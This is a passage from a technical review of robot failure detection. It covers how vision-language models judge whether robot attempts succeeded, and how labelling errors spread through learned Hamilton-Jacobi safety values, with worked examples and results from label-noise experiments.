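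The best detector misjudged about one in four attempts, and its accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. On contact-rich assembly, where an arm fits small parts into a standard task board, no detector's accuracy exceeded 0.60. Success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, which may be visible in only a few dozen pixels. By contrast, a single image of the scene is often enough for a detector to recognise that the robot has moved the wrong object.

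Repeated runs also gave different results. One dataset consists of 30 failed kitchen tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of them as failures in the main test and 17 when Navasardyan and colleagues ran it again on the same recordings for a later experiment.

### Which way do the errors go?

Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards "success" when they read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B. The reasoning often mentioned a problem, left it unresolved and still concluded that the robot had succeeded. After one failed stacking attempt, it included the lines "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, the robot had dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as visible inside the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues followed no fixed protocol and read only a small share of the errors, so their reading does not show how common the bias is.

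Other detectors make the opposite error and label successes as failures. RoboFAC-7B correctly labeled all 30 failures in one dataset, but it also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy of 80.6% comes from a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well.

A single model can err in opposite directions on different questions. On the frames of Tabbara and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 missed many failures and raised few false alarms. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), the model had to identify the outcome of whole attempts, including the type of failure, and it classified most successful attempts as failed grasps. A bias correction that works for one question may therefore make the model's answers to another less accurate.

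More reasoning does not seem to make the models more accurate judges. In FailBench, Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones. Difficult attempts probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this does not show that long reasoning causes mistakes. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* tested the effect of reasoning more directly by varying the reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 was right in 51.2% of cases at low effort and 47.9% at high effort, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 scored 51.6% and 51.2%.

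### Why Guardian does worse on other datasets

Researchers have been trying to build specialised judges for several years. REFLECT, a system from 2023, summarised a robot's recordings so that a language model could explain what had gone wrong. It came with RoboFail, a small collection of failures. AHA later fine-tuned a VLM on simulated failures and reached 64% accuracy on RoboFail's execution errors. In 2025, Guardian reached 86% on the same benchmark, and 77% and 85% on execution errors in two others.

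Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian on about 31,000 examples, many of them failures they constructed from successful recordings. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements so that it missed an object or put it in the wrong place. For real recordings, they either changed the instruction and kept the images, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened.

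In FailBench, Guardian's average was only 0.63. Navasardyan and colleagues also tested InternVL3-8B, the general VLM from which Guardian was fine-tuned:

| Datasets | Guardian | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| UR5-Fail, from the Guardian paper | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| BridgeDataV2-Fail, from the Guardian paper | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Average of the other eleven | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.63 | 0.63 |

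Guardian did about as well on its own two datasets as its paper reports, so a faulty test probably doesn't explain the low average. Fine-tuning improved the model on data similar to its training data and made it slightly worse on other data. Altered instructions and reversed pictures may teach a model to recognise those alterations, but they do little to teach it to tell whether a peg is seated.

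The form of the input may also matter. Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian on pictures taken before and after a single step. In FailBench, only Guardian's own two datasets use such pictures, and the others use videos. Guardian recognised only 30% of the failures in the 30 kitchen videos, which come from RoboFail. It had scored 86% on RoboFail in an earlier test, but there it judged individual steps, both successful and failed, rather than whole tasks. FailBench does not separate the effect of video from that of unfamiliar failures.

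The other four specialised detectors also scored lower than the general models from which they were fine-tuned, by between 0.3 and 8.8 percentage points.

### Results from the newest models

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports a similar pattern with a larger model, a VLM with 27 billion parameters fine-tuned on more than 52,000 robot attempts. It judges an attempt from ten frames and, where available, the final picture from other cameras. Fine-tuning raised its balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on a familiar type of robot, but lowered it slightly, from 79.4% to 78.2%, on robots and laboratories missing from its robot-specific training.

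Chen also tested some of the latest general models, giving them only four frames per attempt. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the familiar robot. On two tasks that were not in RoboJev's robot-specific training, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 96.3%, compared with RoboJev's 92.5%. On 135 videos from the robotics community, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 94.1% of cases, and Astra and Sol were each right in 92.6%.

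These results suggest progress in judging finished attempts. The familiar-robot attempts come from ArmnetBench, which FailBench also uses, and there Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.78. But the two tests used different selections of attempts, and FailBench included robots with two arms. The community videos were also the easier ones, because Chen excluded 65 of the original 200 in which the person labelling them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded.

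Vision-language models that judge finished attempts accurately may be less accurate when they see only a single frame. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) tests single-frame judges, including Astra and Opus 5.5, on end states that can resemble success, such as an object lying beside its target. Claude Fable 5.1 returned no verdict on about 5% of the questions, so using it as a labeller requires a rule for missing answers.

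Even a much better judge would raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 2% of frames were failures and the judge correctly classified 95% of failed frames and 95% of safe ones, only 28% of its alarms would be real.

### Better pictures

Some remedies change the images given to the judge. Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian with images from several cameras. Its accuracy on execution errors was 74% when the images were combined into one and 83% when they were passed separately. With separate images from only one camera, its accuracy was 72%. Tabbara and colleagues combined two views into one image, so separate images might improve their results, although this evidence comes from a model fine-tuned for the task.

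Extra camera views do not help if the judge fails to reconcile them. In one FailBench attempt, some grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and labeled the grasp successful.

Cropping removes irrelevant parts of the picture. Navasardyan and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a box around the region that would decide the outcome. The model then judged the cropped recording. Cropping raised its average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

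The gain was largest, at 10.7 points, on a simulated dataset with small objects in a wide scene, and only 2.3 points on contact-rich assembly. In a test with Gemma-4-31B as the judge, blacking out the area around the box worked almost as well as cropping, which suggests that the benefit comes from removing distractions. Cropping could be risky for spills, because candy may roll outside the box.

### Better models and combined verdicts

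Fine-tuning is most promising when the training data closely match the robot and the failures it will meet. Varied training data also help. Pacaud and colleagues raised accuracy on RoboFail from 65% to 69% by training only on simulated failures, to 71% with only real recordings, and to 78% with both. These figures include errors in plans as well as in their execution.

Chen limited the damage from fine-tuning by penalising answers that differed from the original model's on part of the training data. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one in 89.0% of pairs. A version without the penalty did so in 84.7%, but each version was trained only once.

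Letting several judges vote helps only slightly. A majority vote of the three strongest FailBench detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. We would expect about 0.83 if the detectors made their mistakes independently, but their errors overlap. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

Agreement between models can still help select labels. To create part of RoboJev's training data, Chen had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol judge each attempt. He kept a label only if both models gave the same outcome a probability of at least 90%, and he discarded it if Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the attempt and disagreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but models can also agree on a wrong one. In FailBench, eleven detectors were all wrong on the same 59 attempts.

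### Human review

People can check the cases in which a VLM is uncertain or several VLMs disagree. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with failure detectors, choosing uncertain trajectories for labelling helped a great deal for some policies but not all. This depends on the judge's confidence, which is less reliable on unfamiliar robots. In Chen's tests, the average gap between RoboJev's predicted probabilities and the observed success rates rose from 3.2 percentage points on the familiar robot to 14.8 on the others.

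Reviewers need to sample the frames that a VLM did not flag as well as check its alarms. In the example with 10,000 frames, a reviewer who checked all 583 alarms would remove 470 false alarms, but 87 missed failures would remain among the 9,417 frames that the VLM did not flag.

For a spill, the order of the frames provides another check. Spilled candy stays on the table, so one "failure" verdict followed by many "safe" verdicts is probably wrong. If most verdicts change to "failure" after a certain frame, the spill probably began near that point, and a person can find the exact frame in a few seconds. A brief touch is harder to check this way, because the next frame may be safe again. Labelling the candy trajectories by hand was already quick, so a VLM would save little time there. It would save more if users kept adding constraints, because each new constraint requires new labels for the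 same recordings.

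## How do wrong labels spread through the safety value?

Some labels will be wrong no matter who labels the frames, and the classifier will turn some of them into wrong margins. Computing V then spreads these errors to states whose own margins are correct. How far they spread depends on the kind of error and on how many other routes the robot has.

### A bound that only helps with small errors

Let ℓ be the correct margin and ℓ̂ the learned one, with safety values V and V̂. If the two margins differ by at most ε in every state, then V and V̂ also differ by at most ε.

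Without a discount, this follows from the definition of V. On any trajectory, ℓ̂ is at most ε higher than ℓ at the moment when ℓ is lowest, so the lowest ℓ̂ is at most ε above the lowest ℓ. Swapping the two margins gives the same limit in the other direction. Each policy's minimum margin therefore changes by at most ε, and so does the best of these minimums.

With a discount, the proof uses two properties of the Bellman equation. Adding ε to the margin everywhere adds ε to V, as Agrawal and colleagues showed for their adjustable threshold. Raising the margin anywhere cannot lower V, because the right-hand side of the equation never falls when ℓ or V rises. Since ℓ̂ is at most ℓ + ε, V̂ is at most V + ε, and swapping the margins shows that V is at most V̂ + ε. Both properties still hold when the equation averages over random next states, so the bound also covers world models with random predictions.

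The bound is useful when the classifier misplaces the boundary slightly. Suppose the margin is the signed distance to the disc that the simulated car must avoid, and the learned disc has a radius of 49 centimetres instead of 50. The margin is then 1 centimetre too high everywhere, so V is at most 1 centimetre too high, and a filter threshold of 0.01 corrects for this error.

Even a small ε can change the sign of V where V is close to zero. Li and colleagues warn of this in reach-avoid problems, where their discount gives a late success a value near zero, which a numerical error can make negative.

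The bound is almost uninformative when a label is flipped. If the classifier outputs ±1, a wrong sign changes the margin by 2, but V and V̂ both lie between −1 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 2 anyway. The bound also depends only on the largest error, so one misclassified state in a million gives the same ε as random guessing.

### False failures block the paths through them

When a classifier mistakes harmless states for failures, the unsafe set grows to contain every state from which the robot cannot avoid ending up in either a true failure or a harmless state labeled as one.

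The simulated car, with its turning radius R of 0.8 metres, shows how far a small mistake can reach. Suppose the classifier marks an empty disc of radius r as a failure. A car heading for the centre of this disc must begin its tightest turn at a distance of at least

√((R + r)² − R²) = √(r² + 2rR).

| Radius of the false disc | Distance at which the car must start turning |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 13 cm |
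| 10 cm | 41 cm |
| 50 cm | 102 cm |

For small discs, the distance grows with the square root of r, so halving r shortens it by only about 30%. But the affected region is narrow. For the 1-centimetre disc and a given heading, it is at most 2 centimetres wide, because a car whose straight path misses the disc doesn't need to turn. In open space, the mistake causes a slight detour. In the simulation, it may not affect the car's path at all, because the car moves 5 centimetres per time step and can pass over such a small disc between two checks of the margin.

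A false disc does more harm next to a real obstacle. The car may be able to avoid either one alone but not both, for instance if the only way around the obstacle leads through the false disc.

The worst case is a corridor too narrow for the car to turn back, which takes a width of 2R = 1.6 metres. If the corridor is 1.5 metres wide and the classifier mistakes a shadow across the whole floor for a failure, the safety value marks the car as unsafe anywhere in the corridor as long as it faces the shadow. Without a discount, this is true whether the shadow is 1 metre away or 100.

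A discount shortens the reach of both true and false failures. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which introduced SQRL, describes its discount as a limit on how far back the failure signal travels. With outputs of ±1, γ = 0.99 and a threshold of zero, the shadow covers the last 68 steps of the corridor, or 3.4 metres.

A robot that can stop can wait in front of the shadow forever, so its avoid-only value stays positive, but it still cannot reach a goal on the other side. In the candy-bag example, suppose the goal is a tray that the robot can reach only by the slow lift. If the classifier marks the slow lift as a failure, the reach-avoid value of the bag at rest drops from 1 to −1, although its avoid-only value does not change.

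In one of Yang and Sibai's simulated tasks, a robot drives to a goal past a round obstacle. An earlier method, ROCBF, learned a barrier function that wrongly classed part of the area where the experts drove as unsafe. The robot never collided, but it reached its goal in 9.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a barrier function trained on true labels. The two methods also used different training states, so wrong labels may not explain the whole difference.

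### Missed failures matter when the robot can use them

If the classifier misses a failure, V̂ is non-negative wherever the robot can stay forever in states the classifier labels safe. The mistake therefore doesn't make V̂ wrongly non-negative outside the failure set if every path into the missed region first crosses failures that the classifier detects.

Suppose the classifier recognises only the outer ring of the disc as unsafe and labels the middle safe. The car cannot reach the middle without crossing the ring, so V̂ is correct everywhere outside the disc. The ring only needs to be thicker than 5 centimetres, so that the car cannot jump over it in one time step.

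A dent in the edge of the disc is not protected in this way, because it is open to the outside. The car cannot stay in the dent, since the car's tightest turning circle is 1.6 metres across and the disc is only 1 metre across. But a car travelling almost along the edge can cut through the dent and leave without an alarm, and V̂ wrongly counts that path as safe. If the missed region is a strip that runs right through the disc, the car can drive in at one end and out at the other, and V̂ wrongly counts that path as safe too.

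*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* describes a critic that makes the mechanism easy to see. The 2024 paper trains a network b(s, a), which is near 1 for unsafe actions and near 0 for safe ones. In each round, it gives every recorded transition from s to s′ a new label:

y = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′).

Here i(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. If i(s) is 1, y is 1 whatever happens next, so nothing later can correct a false failure label. If i(s) is 0, y depends entirely on the next state, so later failures can correct a missed one. The undiscounted safety Bellman equation has the same asymmetry, because the minimum can only lower V below ℓ.

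If the classifier misses one frame of a spill but recognises the next, V is negative in both. If it misses a brief touch, no later frame shows the contact, so the error is not corrected in this way.

The maximum over actions makes lasting gaps dangerous, because an action that causes an overlooked spill can have a higher value than a cautious action that is actually safe. Suppose the arm is holding the bag at an angle, and the classifier fails to recognise candy on a patterned cloth to the right of the bag. The margins in this example are invented.

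| Action | What happens | Lowest correct margin | Lowest learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the bag down | The candy stays in the bag | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tip the bag to the left | Candy lands on the bare table | −1 | −1 |
| Tip the bag to the right | Candy lands on the cloth | −1 | 0.7 |

With the learned margins, the safety policy tips the bag to the right instead of setting it down, as it would with the correct ones. The filter would then cause a spill that the arm could have prevented from that state.

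A false failure among several actions does less damage, because the maximum can still come from another safe action as long as one remains. A single missed failure, however, can be enough to attract the policy. Suppose a robot in an unsafe state has 20 different ways to fail, and the classifier permanently overlooks each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that it overlooks at least one is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

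Some checks that detect other faults can miss wrong labels. *When World Models Lie* discusses a filter that compares V with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation and becomes more cautious when they disagree. The paper notes that the two can agree even if the world model is wrong, because V was learned from that model. The check can miss wrong labels for a similar reason, since V̂ may solve the equation for ℓ̂ perfectly even when ℓ̂ is wrong. The paper's remedy, which compares predicted latent states with observed ones, would not help either, because a world model can predict exactly where the candy will land while the classifier wrongly classifies the result as safe.

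### Labels that come too early or too late

Some labelling errors have no effect at all. Let F be the failure set and U its unsafe set, and suppose a labeller marks a different set G. If G contains F and lies inside U, then the unsafe set computed from G is again U. The proof has two halves:

- From a state in U, every policy leads into F and therefore into G. The state is unsafe for G too.
- From a state outside U, some policy never enters F. It never enters U either, because failure would then be unavoidable. It therefore never enters G, and the state is safe for G too.

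When G is the whole unsafe set, this is the argument that Qadri and colleagues used for safe demonstrations.

In the five-state candy example, the unsafe set is {3, 4, 5} whether a labeller marks the failure from the moment the candy falls out, from the moment it starts sliding, or from the yank. Marking the slow lift as well would be a real mistake, because the arm can still set the bag down from there. For a car driving straight at the disc, failure becomes unavoidable 1.02 metres from the centre, and the car touches the edge about 0.52 seconds later. A labeller could mark such a crash up to 10 frames early without changing the result.

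Late labels can also be harmless. G can omit part of F, as long as G lies inside U and the robot cannot avoid G once it has entered F. Every policy then leads from U into F and on into G. A spill meets this condition, so it makes no difference if the labeller notices the spilled candy a second late. A brief touch does not meet it, because the robot may have withdrawn before the first frame labelled as a failure.

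Without a discount, the result holds only if V uses the dynamics for which failure was unavoidable. Early labels can help if V is discounted. Suppose the candy takes 15 steps to fall out after a yank. With outputs of ±1, γ = 0.9 and a threshold of zero, V is negative for only the 6 steps before the first failure label. If the failure labels begin 10 steps before the spill, V is negative for all 15 steps.

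Early labels can cause errors because the classifier has to learn them from pictures. *ValueFormer* (2026), a method for detecting failures while a robot works, scores each frame of a recording. Before a mistake, its training labels follow the same curve as in a successful run, because nothing in those frames shows that the run will fail. According to the paper, marking those frames as failing worsens the predictions on successful runs. A similar problem arises with the car, because its heading determines whether it is doomed at 0.9 metres from the disc's centre. If the classifier ignored the heading, correct early labels would lead it to wrongly mark cars driving away as failing.

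The exact time a mistake began is hard to obtain. *ValueFormer* estimates this from the number of stages the robot had completed, treating all stages as equally long. If a robot fails in the third of four stages, the estimate falls halfway through the recording, however long the stages took.

### Random errors under a minimum and a maximum

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each safe state as a failure with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a run of H safe steps has no false alarms is then (1 − p)^H. At p = 4.8%, the rate that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had on single frames, 91.5% of safe 50-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. To reduce the share of runs with a false alarm to 5%, the rate per frame would have to be about 0.1%.

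V depends on the best available run, though, so it also matters how many alternatives the robot has. Let each state lead to b different next states, and let q_k be the probability of finding a path of k states without a false alarm. Then q_0 = 1 and

q_{k+1} = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − q_k)^b).

A state begins a clean path only if it is free of a false alarm and at least one of its b successors also begins a clean path. With the miss rate m in place of 1 − p, the same formula gives the chance that a robot that has already failed can keep moving through failures that the classifier misses. The table uses a miss rate of 43.6%, from the same test of Gemini.

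| Next states to choose from | Safe states without a clean 50-state path | Failed states with a 50-state path of missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 26% |

With two or three real alternatives, scattered false failures barely spread beyond the mislabeled states. Missed failures, by contrast, are harmless when the robot has few choices, but once b times m exceeds 1, the robot has a fair chance of finding an endless path through them. Real robots have fewer alternatives than actions. For example, the car's three steering commands lead to almost the same place after one step.

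Noise in the size of the margin has similar effects. When margins are averaged over 100 steps, independent errors with a mean of zero largely cancel, and the error in the average has a tenth of their standard deviation. Taking the minimum instead favors the most negative errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero. If the true margin is 0.8 throughout a run and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the lowest learned margin averages about −0.2, so a safe run looks like a failure.

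The maximum over actions has the opposite effect and biases the value upward. If 10 actions are equally safe and their estimated values contain independent errors of the same kind, the highest estimate is about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Nakamura and colleagues trained V for the simulated car with double Q-learning, a standard method for reducing this bias. The method helps with errors that arise while the network is learning Q, but it cannot correct for a classifier that gives a spill a high margin, because the exact V is then too high as well.

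### Why a classifier's errors come in clumps

The calculations above assume that every state gets a fresh, independent error. But a trained classifier gives the same output each time it receives the same latent state, and usually gives similar outputs for similar states. Consecutive frames of a run look alike, so if one is a false failure, the next probably is too.

At the same error rate of 4.8%, the errors could therefore affect every label in 4.8% of runs and none in the others. Far fewer runs would contain a false failure than the 91.5% calculated above, but the robot would find it harder to get around the mistake. A solid block of false failures can close a corridor. If the block consists of missed failures instead, the robot has room to stay inside it, however low the overall miss rate is.

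Some of these errors are unavoidable even with perfect labels. Mootz and colleagues consider all the states that an encoder maps to the same latent state. If an action is safe in some of them and hazardous in others, any filter that relies on the latent state must be wrong about at least one.

To measure how often this happens, they group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. For example, if a cell contains 99 safe transitions and one hazard, the filter must refuse all 100.

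Wrong labels would increase the overlap quickly. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of safe transitions as hazards, a cell with 100 safe transitions has a 63% chance of containing at least one such label. The filter would then reject the whole cell unnecessarily. In practice, Mootz and colleagues use a trained classifier, which is less coarse because it can treat transitions within a cell differently.

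A classifier can also outvote wrong labels. Suppose it gives the same output x to all frames in some small region, and a share f of them carry the label "failure". Under the hinge loss of Nakamura and colleagues, which averages over each class separately, the cost of the region is proportional to

(1 − f)(δ − x)/N_safe + f(δ + x)/N_fail

for x between −δ and δ, where N_safe and N_fail are the numbers of frames with each label in the whole dataset. The cost is lowest at x = −δ if f/(1 − f) is greater than N_fail/N_safe, and at x = δ if it is smaller. The region therefore counts as a failure as soon as its share of failure labels exceeds the share in the whole dataset.

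If 5% of all frames are labelled "failure", a harmless region becomes a false failure when more than 5% of its frames are mislabelled. But the classifier still recognises a region of real failures even if the labeller missed 90% of them. Tabbara and colleagues print a version of the loss that sums over the frames without averaging each class, so a region is classified as a failure only when most of its frames are labelled "failure".

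This voting works only while the classifier cannot distinguish the frames in a region. A large network can memorise individual frames. *Planning to Learn* (2026) shows such memorisation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 30% of the training labels flipped. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the probability the network gave to the wrong labels fell early in training, then rose for the rest of training as the network memorised them. Memorisation could likewise turn random labelling errors into permanent errors in a safety filter's ℓ. The small classifiers of Nakamura and colleagues, with two or three layers, may be less prone to this, but nobody seems to have checked.

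### What label-noise experiments show

No one seems to have published an experiment that deliberately flips failure labels and measures the effect on a Hamilton-Jacobi safety value. Nakamura and colleagues leave it to future work to study how errors pass from one learned component to the next. The available evidence comes from related methods.

Yang and Sibai came closest to testing realistic labeling mistakes. They trained barrier functions on states that a reference controller had visited, once with labels from their learned constraint and once with true labels.

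| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and round obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai call the two sets of results comparable, which is fair for the first three tasks but not for the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor gap came from using a coarse search over possible actions as a shortcut in learning the constraint. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor collided in 9.3% of runs. Yang and Sibai do not report how many of the learned labels were wrong. Their labels also describe the unsafe set directly, so the experiment does not show how errors spread backwards from a failure set.

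In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) train a robot using labels on parts of a run, each stating whether the robot has broken an unknown safety rule yet. A network estimates how much each step contributed to a violation, and a policy then learns to keep violations low. They flipped each label with a fixed probability and trained each policy on 1,000 labelled runs. The table shows the average safety cost, which is the total of the violations in a run.

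| Simulated robot | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that costs stayed near or below the permitted limit with up to 10% wrong labels. The one-legged Hopper is an exception. Its average cost reached 33.9 with 5% wrong labels, and in another of their tests 30.8 counted as a violation. The standard deviation of its results also rose from 4.7 with no wrong labels to 55.2 with 20%. Wrong labels mainly made the other robots more cautious. At the highest share of wrong labels, AntRun's reward fell by 37% and CarRun's by 19%.

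These numbers probably understate the risk for a safety value. The cost in *TraCeS* is a sum over many steps, so errors can partly cancel, whereas a safety value is a minimum over time, which keeps the worst error. The wrong labels were also independent of one another.

*PAVE* (2026) also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. In its test, a robot policy learned partly from a critic's verdicts on its own attempts. Flipping 10% of these verdicts at random lowered the policy's score on a simulated benchmark from 87.0 to 83.8, and flipping 20% lowered it to 82.7. The paper warns that systematic errors on rare recovery states are a different risk, which random flips do not test. Those states matter most for a safety filter, because the filter takes over when the robot needs to recover.

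*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests only false alarms, using a language model that learns the safety rules of small grid worlds from danger warnings. In two of the five worlds, the model's results did not change even at a false-alarm rate of 50%. In a world where the agent had to avoid pushing boxes to places where it could not retrieve them, its score fell from 43 to 35 at a rate of 10%. Unlike the safety Bellman equation, the model could compare several episodes and discount warnings that made no sense.

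Safety can depend on which frames are labelled, as well as on how many labels are wrong. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a few hundred labels to help select safe recordings, then trains a policy to imitate those recordings. When the labels came from different random samples, the sets of tasks with safe policies overlapped by 85% on average, but by only 61% with 100 labels. Retraining on the same labels from different starting points gave an overlap of 95%. A researcher who retrains a filter several times on one labelled dataset may therefore underestimate how much its safety depends on that dataset.

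Some losses are designed to tolerate wrong labels, but none of the latent safety filters described so far uses one. In *Planning to Learn*, models trained with one such loss, the horizon loss, made fewer errors than models trained with cross-entropy at every noise level. For the image network ResNet-50, the difference in error rate grew from 3.3 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped to 7.3 points when 50% were.

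The nearest equivalent in safety research is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which learns a safety cost from comparisons between runs and credits a "tolerance buffer" with making the method more robust. In a navigation task, making 5% of the comparisons wrong raised the distance between the learned and true cost distributions from 16.8 to 24.5 for the new method and from 42.7 to 53.4 for a standard method. The new method was more accurate in both cases, but its error grew by 46%, compared with 25% for the standard method, so this result is weak evidence of robustness to noise.

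Other researchers make the loss asymmetric. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2023) penalises a missed unsafe state more heavily than a false alarm, because the consequences are worse. This protects against the classifier's mistakes when the labels are right, but it also gives more weight to every safe frame wrongly labelled a failure. If a hinge loss is summed over frames and weights failures ten times as heavily as safe frames, the classifier will mark a harmless region as a failure once more than one in eleven of its frames is wrongly labelled.

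## What if the image does not show the failure, or annotators disagree?

The wrong labels discussed so far had correct versions that the filter could in principle have learned. For some states, the filter can't learn the correct label, or people don't agree on one. The camera may not record the quantity that matters, such as the temperature of a pan, which calls for a better sensor. The encoder may drop information that the camera recorded, which calls for a better encoder. Or people may look at the same scene and disagree about where failure begins, in which case someone has to decide what should count as failure.

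### A hot plate and two cameras

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied overheating in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* because an infrared camera shows it much better than a colour camera. They could control how much information the filter had about the failure by adding or removing the infrared images.

In the simulation, a car drives on a floor with a round hot plate with a radius of 0.5 metres. The car heats up on the plate and cools elsewhere at twice that rate. Its heat ranges from 0 to 1, and any state with a heat above 0.8 is a failure. In the infrared image, a hotter car is brighter. In the colour image, an overheated car looks burnt only after it has left the plate, and it still looks burnt after it has cooled.

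Kim and colleagues recorded 4,000 random drives and labelled them with the true heat. They trained one filter on colour images alone and another on both kinds of image, then placed a cool, stationary car on the plate. The filter trained on both accelerated the car off the plate in time, but the colour-only filter left it there until it overheated.

### How a filter learns to avoid seeing failure

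The labels were correct, so they did not cause this behaviour. The world model cannot distinguish a hot car on the plate from a cool one using colour images. It can learn only that some cars look burnt when they leave the plate and that no car looks burnt while on it.

Suppose 30% of the recorded cars looked burnt when they left. The classifier outputs −1 for a burnt-looking car and +1 for any other, and the Bellman equation averages over possible outcomes.

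| Action from a cool start | What happens | Correct value | Value from colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the plate | The car stays below the limit | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Stay on the plate | The car overheats | −1 | 1 |

The safety policy picks the action with the higher value, so the car stays on the plate. This policy is the best one for the margin it was given, because no image shows a burnt car, but the real car still fails.

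An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem. On test drives, the colour-only classifier missed about 5% of the failed frames, or 1.3% of all frames. It raised false alarms on 10.4% of all frames, probably in part because cars that had cooled still looked burnt. The few missed failures still misled the policy because they occurred where the car could stay.

### What a classifier does when it has to guess

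Hidden quantities also affect a classifier before any policy exploits its errors. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) gives an example with two random numbers, each distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The robot can observe only one of them, and it fails if their sum is at least 1, which happens in 12.5% of cases.

The chance of failure is only 50% even when the visible number is at its maximum of 1. A classifier that minimises its total errors therefore never predicts failure, no matter how much data it has.

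The hinge loss of Nakamura and colleagues averages over safe and failed frames separately, so the classifier predicts failure wherever the chance of failure exceeds the overall rate of 12.5%, which happens when the visible number is above 0.25. It detects 94% of failures but also flags 29% of the safe cases. No loss can supply the missing number, so the choice of loss only determines whether the classifier errs towards missed failures or false alarms.

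### Measuring how much an image reveals about safety

Kim and colleagues propose mutual information as a measure of how well an observation X reveals the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes.

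Suppose 20% of frames are failures, half of them plainly visible and the other half indistinguishable from safe frames. The entropy of the safe/failure label is 0.72 bits before seeing the image and 0.45 bits on average afterwards, so the image removes 37% of the uncertainty. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a classifier could be right 90% of the time by labeling a frame safe unless the failure is visible, yet it would miss half the failures.

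Nobody can calculate H(Y | X) exactly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the mutual information:

1. They freeze the world model's image encoder and collect new labelled trajectories.
2. They train a linear probe, a classifier with a single layer, to predict the probability of failure from the encoder's output.
3. They adjust the probe's confidence on a separate part of the data.
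4. On the remaining data, they measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), and subtract this from H(Y).

The cross-entropy is never lower than H(Y | X), apart from sampling error, so the result cannot exceed the true mutual information.

| Images | Probe's accuracy, simulation | Uncertainty removed, simulation | Uncertainty removed, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
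| Colour | 86.4% | 18.2% | 22.1% |
| Infrared | 98.2% | 90.9% | 80.1% |
| Both | 98.1% | 90.3% | 85.3% |

Accuracy with the colour images is fairly good, but the images remove less than a quarter of the uncertainty. The real-robot figures are rough because the final measurement used only four trajectories.

The score can be low even when the camera image contains the relevant information. The probe works on the encoder's output, and the encoder may have dropped that information or kept it in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. The score also describes single images, whereas a world model can combine several.

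### Extra sensors during training only

In the real-robot experiment, an arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must lift it before the wax overheats. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 trajectories under human control, with the arm moving only up and down. They labelled a frame as a failure when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 72°C. (One version of the paper gives the camera's range as 57 to 72°C and the threshold as 77°C, but these two upper figures were probably swapped, since a threshold outside the range could never be reached.)

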